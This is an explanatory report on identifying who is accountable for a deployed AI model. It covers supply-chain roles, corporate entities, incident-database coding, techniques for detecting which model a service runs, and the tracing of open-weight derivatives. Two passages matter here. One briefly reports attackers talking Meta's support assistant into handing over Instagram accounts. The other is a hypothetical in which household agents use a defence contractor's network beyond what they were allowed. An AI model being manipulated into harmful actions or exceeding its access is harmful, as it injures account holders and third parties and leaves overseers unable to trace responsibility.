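# Identifying the accountable entity behind a deployed AI model

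## The parties behind a model in use

Identifying the accountable entity behind a deployed AI model means establishing which company or individual a rule or a court can hold to a duty for that model while people are using it. The question comes up after a chatbot has leaked private data or given a customer dangerous advice, and also earlier, when a regulator needs to know who must file a report or run a test. The answer would be easy if one firm trained the model, ran it and sold it under its own name, and a few large firms come close to this. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot all at once. In other cases, several firms may be involved in providing a single chatbot, and the user usually sees the name of only one.

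### From the chat window back to the developer

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) uses a customer-service chatbot to illustrate the chain of parties involved. One organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, a client developer adds safety filters and specialist knowledge, and users then shape the chatbot through their inputs.

The customer knows the shop, which put the bot on its site and decides what the bot is for. That makes the shop the deployer, which EU law defines as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private use. The shop probably did not write the software. It may subscribe to a product from an application company that built the chat window, connected it to the stock database and wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation.

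The application company may not get its model directly from the firm that trained it. It may instead use a cloud host, which runs models on its own machines and charges for access, or a reseller, which buys access and sells it on. If the reseller sells the model under its own brand, a practice called white-label resale, the shop may never see the developer's name on any document.

There may also be a downstream modifier, which alters a model that another party made and uses or offers the result. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a healthcare app developer that fine-tunes another organisation's language model. The application company can also be the modifier.

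The original developer, at the far end of the chain, trained the model's weights, the numbers that produce its outputs. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, copy and run, the model is open-weight. EU law uses a separate term, "provider", for whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A model and the finished chatbot built on it can therefore have different providers.

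Each of these firms has owners. A parent company controls another company, its subsidiary, usually by holding most of the shares. The parent may have its own parent, and at the top are the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. A chain of five firms therefore has five ownership structures, which can overlap, since a cloud host may also be an investor in the developer whose model it runs. Cen and colleagues represent the industry as a network for similar reasons. A firm can both supply another and buy from it, and some supply paths loop back to the firm where they began.

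The firms in the chain often cannot see what the others have done either. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation can add its own system prompt, often without the others knowing. Two services that run the same model can therefore behave quite differently, and a fault may lie in instructions that the developer never saw. The paper calls each party's limited view of the others the "accountability horizon", an existing term.

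*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a business that uses AI may not know about the risks it is supposed to manage. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may have created a risk without noticing. Or the risk may come from the way the parts interact, so that it appears only once the system is running. When harm comes from such an interaction, the paper argues that it makes no doctrinal sense to hold one member of the supply chain wholly responsible. Dividing the responsibility requires a complete list of the firms involved, but the list does not settle each firm's share.

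### Brand, service, model and legal entity

Everyday speech uses one name for four different things. In April 2026 hackers found they could talk Meta's AI support assistant into linking existing Instagram accounts to their own email addresses. They took over several well-known accounts, including one from the Obama White House. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI incidents, includes the case. In this case, the four things are as follows.

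| Term | What it is | In the Instagram case |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | A name under which a firm offers its products | Instagram |
| Service | The product people use, which runs one or more models behind a brand | Meta's AI support assistant |
| Model | The trained weights, with a name and version, that produce the outputs | Not given in the study's account |
| Legal entity | A company or other body that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name | "Meta" in the study; the parent company's full name is Meta Platforms, Inc. |

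The differences between brand, service, model and legal entity matter when someone wants to act. A customer can complain about a brand and a journalist can test a service, but a fix for a dangerous flaw has to reach the model in every service that runs it, and a court order has to bind a legal entity. The four also change at different speeds. A company can replace the model behind a service overnight without changing the brand or the interface, so a test in June may reveal little about the model that answered a customer in March.

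The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, instructs its editors not to merge a company with its product or a parent with its subsidiary (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). For example, editors should list Waymo LLC, the company, as a developer and Waymo Driver, its driving software, as a system. In the database, a deployer can be anyone who intentionally used the system, including an attacker, whereas the EU definition excludes people acting privately. Someone who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate could therefore be a deployer under the database's definition but not the EU's, so a count of "deployers" means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

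Legal entities need more care than the other three because of how company law works. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on AI agents and liability, gives the textbook description of a corporation as an entity that can hold property, make contracts and be a party to a lawsuit in its own name. Limited liability follows from that separateness. Shareholders can lose what they put into the company, but its creditors cannot ordinarily collect the rest from them. The same rule applies when the shareholder is another company, so a parent does not owe its subsidiary's debts merely because it owns the subsidiary. A corporate group with forty companies is therefore forty legal persons. To collect from the parent, a claimant has to show that the parent itself did something wrong, or persuade a court to disregard the separation, which courts do sparingly. A claimant who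 sues the wrong member of a group may lose, or may win against a company that has no money.

Naming a corporate group therefore does not identify the defendant, and lawyers in the lawsuits of late 2026 dealt with this by naming specific legal entities. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy organisations sue what the public would call five AI companies, but the complaint lists seven defendants. Three of the companies appear once each, as Anthropic PBC, Google LLC and Meta Platforms, Inc. OpenAI appears twice, as OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and so does SpaceX, as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. Google's publicly traded parent, Alphabet, is not listed. The two SpaceX names differ only in their legal suffix. Atherton and McGregor let editors merge records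 that differ only in this way, as long as the sources show that both names mean the same entity. That rule is sensible for a database, but an editor who skipped the check would merge the two SpaceX defendants into one.

California's attorney general also sued OpenAI, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", placeholders for parties whose names the plaintiff does not yet know. The placeholders let a plaintiff start a case before identifying every defendant and add the missing names later, using a court's power to demand documents. They are routine in Californian pleadings, so they are no sign that OpenAI is unusually opaque.

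### Four questions, and what breaks the trail

An investigator who starts from a running service has to establish which model it runs, which company operates it, who owns that company, and which of these parties carries the legal duty. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Recognising the model reveals who trained it, but not necessarily who is running this copy. The website's terms of use may identify the operator, but that operator may be a company with one director and no assets. Even when all the parties are known, the duty depends on the statute. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

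Three practices make it hard to trace a deployed model to the parties behind it. First, the people in control may own the operator through layers of companies. A chatbot's terms may name a company whose only shareholder is a second company in another country. Second, a company may release a product under its own brand without naming the developer of the underlying model. The makers of the code editor Cursor built Composer 2 on another company's open weights and released it under their own name. Third, people can run copies of a model without the developer knowing who they are. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a rented server does not appear on the developer's customer list.

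The practices also combine. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 whose AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection and sends out a swarm of agents, some of them copies of a cheap open-source model. Three months later the FBI comes to the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, every company's remaining assistant reports that it kept to its instructions, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. In a case like this, the running copy that did the harm may leave nothing to examine, and company records cannot solve that problem. Arbel and colleagues call tying each AI action to a human principal "thin" identification, and they compare it with the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities.

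### How often nobody is named

Allmendinger and colleagues provide a rough measure of the problem, although they built their dataset to study whether companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI goes on to cause. To do this, they had to identify who was behind each incident. They combined the AI Incident Database with two other public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. They merged records that shared an identifier or a news article, and used language models to judge which of the remaining records described the same event. In doubtful cases the models kept records separate, because a wrong merge would erase an incident, whereas a missed merge would only leave a duplicate. This left 9,001 incidents.

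A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then read the records and linked articles for each incident and looked for the parties in three roles. The deployer and the provider follow the EU definitions, and the upstream provider is whoever supplied the component that failed or through which the harm occurred. The model marked each role "named" if the material named the party, "described" if it pointed to a specific party without a name, such as "a US regional bank", and "unknown" if it gave only a category, such as "scammers", or nothing. A fourth mark, for deployers only, covered purely personal use. The model had to support every mark with a word-for-word passage and was not allowed to fill gaps from general knowledge. A second model recoded samples, and the researchers compared the first model's work with a human coder's on 100 incidents and settled disagreements by hand.

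Two of the study's worked examples show how the marks are used. In December 2018 a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon is the named deployer, but the provider is unknown because the reports do not identify the machine's maker. In the other example, a researcher ran photographs of basketball players through emotion-detection software from Microsoft and Face++ and found that both products assigned more negative emotions to black players' faces than to white players'. Both providers are named, and the deployer is a specific but unnamed person, the researcher.

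Misuse, such as fraud, deepfakes and disinformation, accounts for 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents. In 1,706 of these, or 45%, the records name neither a provider nor a deployer. These are the worst cases for identification, and they make up 19% of the whole collection. The warehouse robot incident is not among them, because its record names Amazon but not the robot's maker. The share of incidents with at least one unknown party must therefore be higher than 19%, and could be much higher.

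In 6,771 of the study's incidents, no party files with the SEC. Most of these may still have a well-known company behind them, since the group includes every incident whose only parties are private companies, and OpenAI alone is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. When the researchers also counted upstream component suppliers, only 53 more incidents became attributable to a registered company with usable filings. That figure doesn't show whether the increase was small because reports seldom trace a component to its supplier, because the supplier is often a private firm such as OpenAI, or because the incident already had a registered company attached.

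These findings rest mostly on press reports, so a party marked "unknown" may still be identifiable. Amazon presumably knows who sold it the machine, and a safety inspector could ask. For many incidents, "unknown" means only that no journalist needed the name or managed to get it. The strict coding also increases the number of unknowns. Atherton and McGregor set a similar rule for their editors, who may not list OpenAI or Google as the developer just because those companies are common in the market. A court that could demand documents would find more names than the study did.

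The databases also miss incidents. They hold only what somebody reported publicly or volunteered, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, and companies keep their own incident records internal. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that press coverage leans towards large, English-speaking companies. Small resellers and foreign operators, the hardest parties to identify, are probably the ones most often missing. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues tested press-based data against the reports that California requires companies testing self-driving cars to file with its motor vehicle department. They used the AI Incident Database alone to infer which phase of its life cycle a problem had reached. Agreement with the official reports was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.062 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The test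 concerned timing, not the identity of the parties, but it is a reason to distrust fine distinctions drawn from news coverage.

An incident can count as fully named even if a claimant still does not know whom to sue. Under the codebook, the model must replace a brand with the entity responsible for it (for example, "Instagram by Meta"), and "Meta" is enough. No label requires a company's registered name or records which version of which model was running.

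Public documents have the same gap when researchers start from the companies. Cen and colleagues searched the web month by month from November 2022, beginning with 36 large model developers, and used a language model to extract every business relationship from the pages they found. By October 2026 they had more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. More than half of the organisations appeared in only one or two entries, and dropping these left about 4,500. The resulting map is densest around the big developers and omits private deals, such as a contract between a reseller and the company that built a furniture shop's chatbot.

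## Finding out which model a service runs

An outsider can try to identify the model behind a service in several ways, which vary in effort. Reading the documentation takes minutes, while a good statistical test takes hundreds of requests and a computer that can run the suspected model. Quick checks work when the operator is open or careless. More demanding tests can catch an operator who is hiding something, but they give a probability rather than a definite name. It makes sense to start with the quick checks, because a name found that way reduces the number of models a demanding test has to compare.

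### What the operator publishes

A service's terms of use, help pages or technical report may name the model. Such a statement is some evidence, since a company that names the wrong model has made a false claim about its own product. The usual problem is that these documents don't name the model. Many licences for open-weight models let a company build a product without showing the developer's name to users, and white-label resellers leave it out on purpose.

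The company offering a service can have little connection to the developer of its model, as with Airbnb's support assistant. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises a congressional report. The assistant handles roughly 80,000 guest and host interactions a day on a US-based provider's machines. Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one.

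The congressional investigators got these details from company documents, briefings and written answers that few outsiders could obtain. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), writing with the House's select committee on China, found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. One group of recommendations in their report has the heading "Know What Is Running".

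### Names in the traffic

Requests from an application on a user's computer often include the name of the model that should answer them. The user can read that name by installing a debug proxy, a small program that sits between the application and the internet and records the traffic. A developer can do this for free in about an hour, and one developer used this method on Cursor.

Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor code editor, released the coding model Composer 2 on March 19, 2026. In its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), the company called the model "frontier-level" at coding. The model cost $0.50 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $2.50 per million of output. The company attributed the improvement to its "first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means more bulk training of an existing model, so the phrase implied an earlier model, but the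 company did not say in the post whose it was.

Within hours, a developer who posts as Fynn had sent Cursor's traffic through a debug proxy and found the identifier `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`, VentureBeat reported. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. VibecodeHQ's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* explains that "rl" stands for reinforcement learning (training by reward), "0317" is probably a date in March, and "fast" marks a quicker variant. The identifier also includes the name of the company behind Cursor, Anysphere, which a user of the editor might never have heard of.

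A name like this is good evidence when the operator did not expect anyone to read it, but the operator can change it. Fynn told Cursor to "at least rename the model ID". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception in its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it in Composer 2, so the same check a week later would probably have found nothing. The check also finds nothing when an application sends the user's text to its own server and the server calls the model, which is how most chatbots on websites work. Asking the chatbot is unreliable because the operator can instruct it to give any name.

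### The tokenizer, and how Cursor's dispute ended

Every language model has a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and different model families cut the same text differently. Many services report a token count with each response because they charge by the token. A tester can therefore spend a few cents sending odd strings, such as rare words or long runs of digits, and compare the counts with those of published tokenizers.

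Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, wrote that Composer 2's tokenizer was "identical to our Kimi tokenizer", according to VibecodeHQ. Du concluded that Composer 2 was almost certainly a further fine-tuned version of Moonshot's model, and publicly asked Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell why Cursor was not respecting the licence or paying fees. A second Moonshot employee posted a confirmation, then deleted it.

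The match supported the leaked name, but it would have been weaker evidence alone. Models in one family often share a tokenizer, and anyone training a new model can copy a published one. A mismatch is more informative, because replacing the tokenizer of a finished model means retraining much of the model. The check fails if the service reports no token counts or a reseller alters them.

Cursor admitted the connection on March 20. According to Dataconomy (2026), Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, wrote that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. This figure is relevant to the EU's one-third compute test for modified models. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base next time, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).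 The Decoder credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery, but VentureBeat credits Fynn.

It was harder to establish whether Cursor had complied with the licence. Willison (2026), a programmer who reproduces the clause on his blog, describes Moonshot's licence as a modified version of the MIT licence, a short and permissive standard text. The modification requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5'" on its user interface. The Decoder reported that Cursor had a little over a million daily users, far below the first threshold, so the dispute depended on its revenue. VentureBeat thought Cursor might not have been meeting the requirement.

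Moonshot's official account then responded more warmly than Du had. It congratulated Cursor and wrote that Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others, under an "authorized commercial partnership". Cursor therefore had permission, but it is unclear whether the agreement with Fireworks replaced the display requirement or Moonshot chose not to enforce it. Moonshot's head of pretraining also seems not to have known that Moonshot's partner was serving Cursor, so an investigator who asks a developer whether a model is its own may get a wrong answer from an honest employee.

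Cursor's research team later named the base in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), writing that they chose Kimi K2.5 after testing candidates on coding knowledge, on tracking the state of a program and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code. Rush thanks both the Kimi team and Fireworks in a post on Cursor's site, *A technical report on Composer 2*. Cursor added a line about the technical report to the launch post, which still did not mention Kimi. The next version, Composer 2.5, has the same base, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that by November 2026 Anysphere, which SpaceX had bought in August, was telling the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

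Moonshot has since tightened its terms. Under the licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement before using the model commercially if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot can enforce this only if it knows who is hosting the model and which companies are affiliated with the host.

### Recognising a model by what it writes

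Without a leaked name, the investigator has to work from the model's answers. A model fingerprint is a pattern in a model's outputs or weights that identifies it or its descendants. Tests on the weights need a downloadable copy, which a running service doesn't provide. One output-based tool, LLMmap, sends a set of chosen prompts and estimates how likely each model in a reference collection would be to give those answers. The queries take few resources compared with building the collection, which requires a machine with powerful graphics processors and needs updating whenever somebody releases a new model.

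Fingerprinting finds the known model whose answers are most similar to the service's. If the right model is missing from the collection, the tool may still return the most similar one. Heavy fine-tuning or a long system prompt can also make a model harder to recognise. When the list of candidates is long, even an accurate fingerprint produces many false matches.

Suppose a fingerprint matches the right model but also matches 1% of the wrong ones, and an investigator runs it against 1,000 candidates, one of which is right. The investigator will get about eleven matches, the right model and ten wrong ones. Without other evidence, each match has about a 9% chance of being the right one. The test rules out about 989 candidates, but anyone who stops at the first match will probably accuse the wrong developer.

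If a leaked name or a tokenizer has already cut the list to five models, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.04, and a match is right about 96% of the time. A second fingerprint can also reduce false matches if its errors are unrelated to those of the first, but they often aren't, because both tests are likely to confuse two models that share an ancestor.

### Resellers that keep the developer's name

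White-label resale hides the developer's name, but some resellers instead advertise a famous model and may run a different one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs. An API lets one program call another, and a shadow API sells indirect access to models such as GPT-5 or Gemini, including in countries where the developers do not offer them. The reseller uses its own credentials and does not document where the requests go.

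To find these services, the researchers started from papers accepted at two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Among 2,113 papers with public code, they found 92 projects that called language models through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the same addresses, which led to more projects and resellers, and continued until they found nothing new. The final list had 17 services, which appeared in 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four of the services had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.

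They then tested three of the most popular services on eight models each, for a total of 24 endpoints (addresses that each serve one model). Eleven failed the fingerprint check, and three more gave answers noticeably different from the official model's. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through all three services. Scores for harmful answers were lower than the official model's in some cases and nearly twice as high in others. A safety researcher using one of these services could have published results about the wrong model.

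Zhang and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that an endpoint does not reproduce the official model, which could also happen because the service is unstable. They call a claim deceptive only when the fingerprint points to a specific other model, and even then they say that the match supports this conclusion without proving it or showing what the reseller intended. They do not extend the results to the 14 services they left untested. They picked the three they tested partly for popularity, so the failure rate among obscure resellers could be higher or lower.

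### Testing whether two models are the same

If a service claims to run a particular model, an investigator can compare the service's answers with that model's instead of searching through many candidates. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this comparison as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source.

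1. Choose the prompts. In their main experiments they took 25 random snippets of Wikipedia, each 100 characters long and in one of five languages, and asked the model to continue the text.
2. Collect two samples. One comes from a trusted reference, such as the published weights running on the tester's own computer, and the other from the API. An average of 10 answers per prompt gives 250 answers on each side.
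3. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs, and count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Take the average similarity within the reference sample, add the average similarity within the API sample, and subtract twice the average similarity between the two samples. If both samples come from the same model, a mixed pair is as similar as any other and the result is close to zero. With averages of 0.20 and 0.21 within the samples and 0.19 between them, the result is 0.20 + 0.21 − 0.38 = 0.03.
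5. Find out whether chance could explain the result. Shuffle all the answers together, deal them into two random groups, repeat the calculation, and do this many times. If the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects the claim that the models are the same, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

The fourth step estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between two distributions. The test's median power, or its chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. The differences included watermarks, which are hidden patterns that mark text as machine-made, and quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save money. The test was much weaker against the mildest kind of quantisation. In a harder setting, where it used only characters and not tokens, it detected every swap of one model for another except swaps within Meta's Llama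 family, which it detected only about three times in four.

In the summer of 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies ran for four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They used a stricter 1% level and accepted either of two precision levels as honest. Even so, 11 endpoints failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The researchers disclosed the connection and wrote that they had shared nothing with the company before publication.

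A failed test does not mean that a company swapped the model, because quantisation, a watermark or a programming mistake can also change the outputs. At the time, only two of the companies had disclosed any change that would do so. The cause may matter less for identifying the accountable entity. If an answer harms someone and the endpoint failed the test, the developer has a reason to say that the host changed its model.

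### When the operator cheats only some of the time

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found that an operator can weaken the equality test by replacing the model for only some requests, which it calls randomised substitution. When quantised copies were mixed into the output of smaller models, the test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05. A power of 0.05 is no better than guessing, because a test at the 5% level also flags 5% of honest services. The paper also measured large distances between copies of the same model on different serving software, so the test could wrongly flag an honest host.

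Another method is the rank-based uniformity test. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the tester takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a reference copy, then finds where the API's answer ranks among them. If the two models are the same, the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest. The tester needs the reference model's internal probabilities, and so usually its weights.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is a test built for partial substitution. It scores each answer by how surprising the text is to the claimed model:

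z = (observed surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

An answer that the claimed model wrote should score near zero and very rarely above 3. But honest hosts use different settings, which make all their answers slightly more or less surprising. The test first adjusts for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, until the batch's scores centre on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the limit for this count, the tester runs the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each one, the tester finds the count that 95% of honest audits stay within, then uses the highest of these as the limit.

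The company collected 143,955 answers from real APIs, including 26 honest endpoints for two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. No honest endpoint set off a false alarm more than 6.9% of the time. An audit of 200 requests cost under $0.16 and took a few minutes on one graphics processor. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the adapted versions of the two older tests caught nothing. The table gives API-TAIL's chance of flagging an endpoint that claims to serve Qwen3.8-27B, when testers send requests as an ordinary user would.

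| Model that secretly answers some requests | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a cheaper relative | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from the developer's platform | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

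The last two rows are the same older model from two different hosts. The test usually detects one at 10% but almost never detects the other, even at 25%, so the host's settings can matter as much as the model. An operator who wanted to save money without much risk would substitute the previous release from the same family, which is also the substitution customers are least likely to notice.

TokenRhythm simulated the cheating in these trials by mixing real answers from the substitutes with answers it generated from the claimed model. It separately analysed ten endpoints with unusual settings, such as heavily compressed weights or an added system prompt. The detection rates are therefore for known mixtures and fairly ordinary hosts. The method also needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a service that claims to run a closed model such as GPT or Claude. For those services,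 they can collect reference answers from the developer's official API and use the equality test, though it is weak against mixtures.

### Services that route between models

Many operators use several models openly or for ordinary reasons. A router, the software that picks a model for each request, may send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, or switch models when one host is overloaded. This deceives nobody if the company sells "our assistant" without promising a particular model. Still, the question of which model the service runs has more than one answer.

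An outsider sees only the service's responses, not the rule its router uses to choose a model. If the router sends a random 1% of requests to a second model, an investigator who sends 50 requests has about a 40% chance of reaching that model at least once. If the router sends the second model only medical questions, a test made of Wikipedia snippets will never reach it, however many requests the investigator sends. The rule could also depend on the customer's country or subscription, in which case the investigator and the person who complained may have been using different models.

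Some models in a service never answer the user. Besides its assistant, Airbnb has a fine-tuned model that summarises roughly 250,000 support cases. The summaries presumably go to staff, so a guest could not test that model through the chat window, even though a bad summary might well affect how Airbnb handles their complaint.

Zhang and colleagues warn that an endpoint that passes their checks in one period may serve a different model in the next. The best evidence of which model produced a past answer is the operator's request log, if it records the model and version for each request and the operator has kept it. An outsider would need the operator's cooperation or a legal order to read it.

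## Tracing an open-weight model through copies and modified versions

An investigator who learns that a service runs a closed model, such as GPT or Claude, can go to the developer or its cloud partners for records. An open-weight model offers no such lead. The model behind a chatbot may be a copy made by one unknown party and modified by another, and either could be the accountable entity. The investigator therefore needs to trace the chain of copies and modifications as well as identify the original developer.

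### What people do with released weights

Much of this copying and modifying happens on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. Each upload there has its own page and folder, called a repository. People modify released models in six main ways.

| Change | What someone does | What the result shares with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Re-upload | Copies the files to another account | Every byte |
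| Format conversion | Rewrites the weights for different software | The same numbers in a different layout |
| Quantisation | Stores each number with fewer bits, so the model fits a smaller computer | Approximately the same numbers |
| Fine-tune | Trains the model further on new examples | Numbers that have usually moved a little |
| Merge | Combines two or more models, often by weighted average | A mixture of its parents' numbers |
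| Distillation | Trains a new model on the original's outputs | Some behaviour, but no weights |

Publishers often modify models that others have already modified. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws family trees from the records of 1.86 million Hugging Face models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and thirteen of those were quantised copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own. A company that downloads a model from the last generation may be relying on four earlier publishers. Most downloads are of models closer to the original, though. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which covers only Hugging Face, attributes 7% of downloads to models at least two steps from the original.

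### How many derivatives there are, and how their pages describe them

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) includes a snapshot of 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face. Users created about 100,000 repositories in 2022 and 1.1 million in 2025. Nearly all of them are derivatives. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts fine-tuned models at 99.6% of the total by 2025.

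The largest family is probably Alibaba's Qwen, although the counts differ. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its site, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, in an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba's figure may include models on other sites, such as its own ModelScope.

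Uploaders to Hugging Face can name a model's parent in an optional "base model" field, which nobody verifies. Lan and colleagues examined all 2,751,212 repositories on the site in March 2026 and found usable entries in 25.8%. Popular models were better labelled, but even among the top fifth by downloads, 54.3% had no entry. Some blanks are correct, because an original model has no parent. An entry can also be wrong, because users often copy the details from another repository or edit them in ways that misstate the model's lineage. Counting the wrong entries would require independently testing each model's descent.

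Licences are no more reliable. Among the 97,940 models with over 100 downloads that Erfan and colleagues examined, 27% had no licence in the generated record. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 parents with their children and found a different licence in 15% of pairs. The change was usually from restrictive to permissive terms. Google's Gemma licence bans certain uses, such as generating sexually explicit content, but when children of Gemma models changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such bans. Documentation also gets shorter, with a child's page about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have pages with wording that marks them as automatically generated.

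Replacing a custom licence can make a model harder to trace, because the custom licence names the original developer. If an uploader substitutes a generic one and leaves the "base model" field blank, the page may contain nothing that identifies Google as the original developer.

### Why one model has many hashes

A model's files can provide better evidence than their labels. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 64 characters, which begin 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". If a file on an operator's server has the same hash as a file that Alibaba published, the two files are identical for all practical purposes. A different hash shows only that at least one byte differs, not whether the files are nearly the same or have nothing in common.

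Suppose a developer releases one model, and volunteers publish it in safetensors, a common file format for full-precision weights, and in GGUF, a format people use to run models on their own computers. Each format comes in five precisions, with 16, 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits per number.

2 formats × 5 precisions = 10 files, with 10 different hashes

An investigator who finds the 4-bit GGUF file but has only the hash of the developer's 16-bit safetensors file gets no match. Having all ten hashes would not help unless someone had recorded that they belong together, because hashes don't show whether files come from the same model. A fine-tune would add another ten. Any identifier built on hashes has this problem, and with around 200 new Qwen repositories a day, a list of known hashes for that family alone would soon be out of date.

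Two people who quantise the same model in the same way can get different files. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, trace this to small differences in how computers round numbers during the conversion. They also tried to recreate the quantised files in four popular repositories that disclosed their inputs. With only the information on the repositories' pages, they reproduced none of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After they supplied two missing details, a rounding setting and the precision chosen for each part of the model, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

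A match of this kind is far stronger evidence than a statistical resemblance because it shows exactly how the file came from the original, but it is rarely available. Liu and Tsai checked 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories, and none recorded the computer settings a stranger would need to repeat the conversion with confidence. The GGUF format has no field for these settings.

### What a publisher's signature proves

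A hash doesn't identify who made a file, but a digital signature can. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step process.

1. The publisher's software computes a hash for every file in the release, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer.
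2. It puts the hashes into one list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher holds, and saves the signature in a separate file.
4. A user who downloads the model computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the matching public key.

If the checks succeed, the files are the ones the keyholder signed. How much this reveals about the keyholder depends on the type of key. The specification accepts company certificates and sign-in through an identity provider, but also self-signed certificates and bare keys. A bare key can show that two releases came from the same publisher without revealing who that publisher is.

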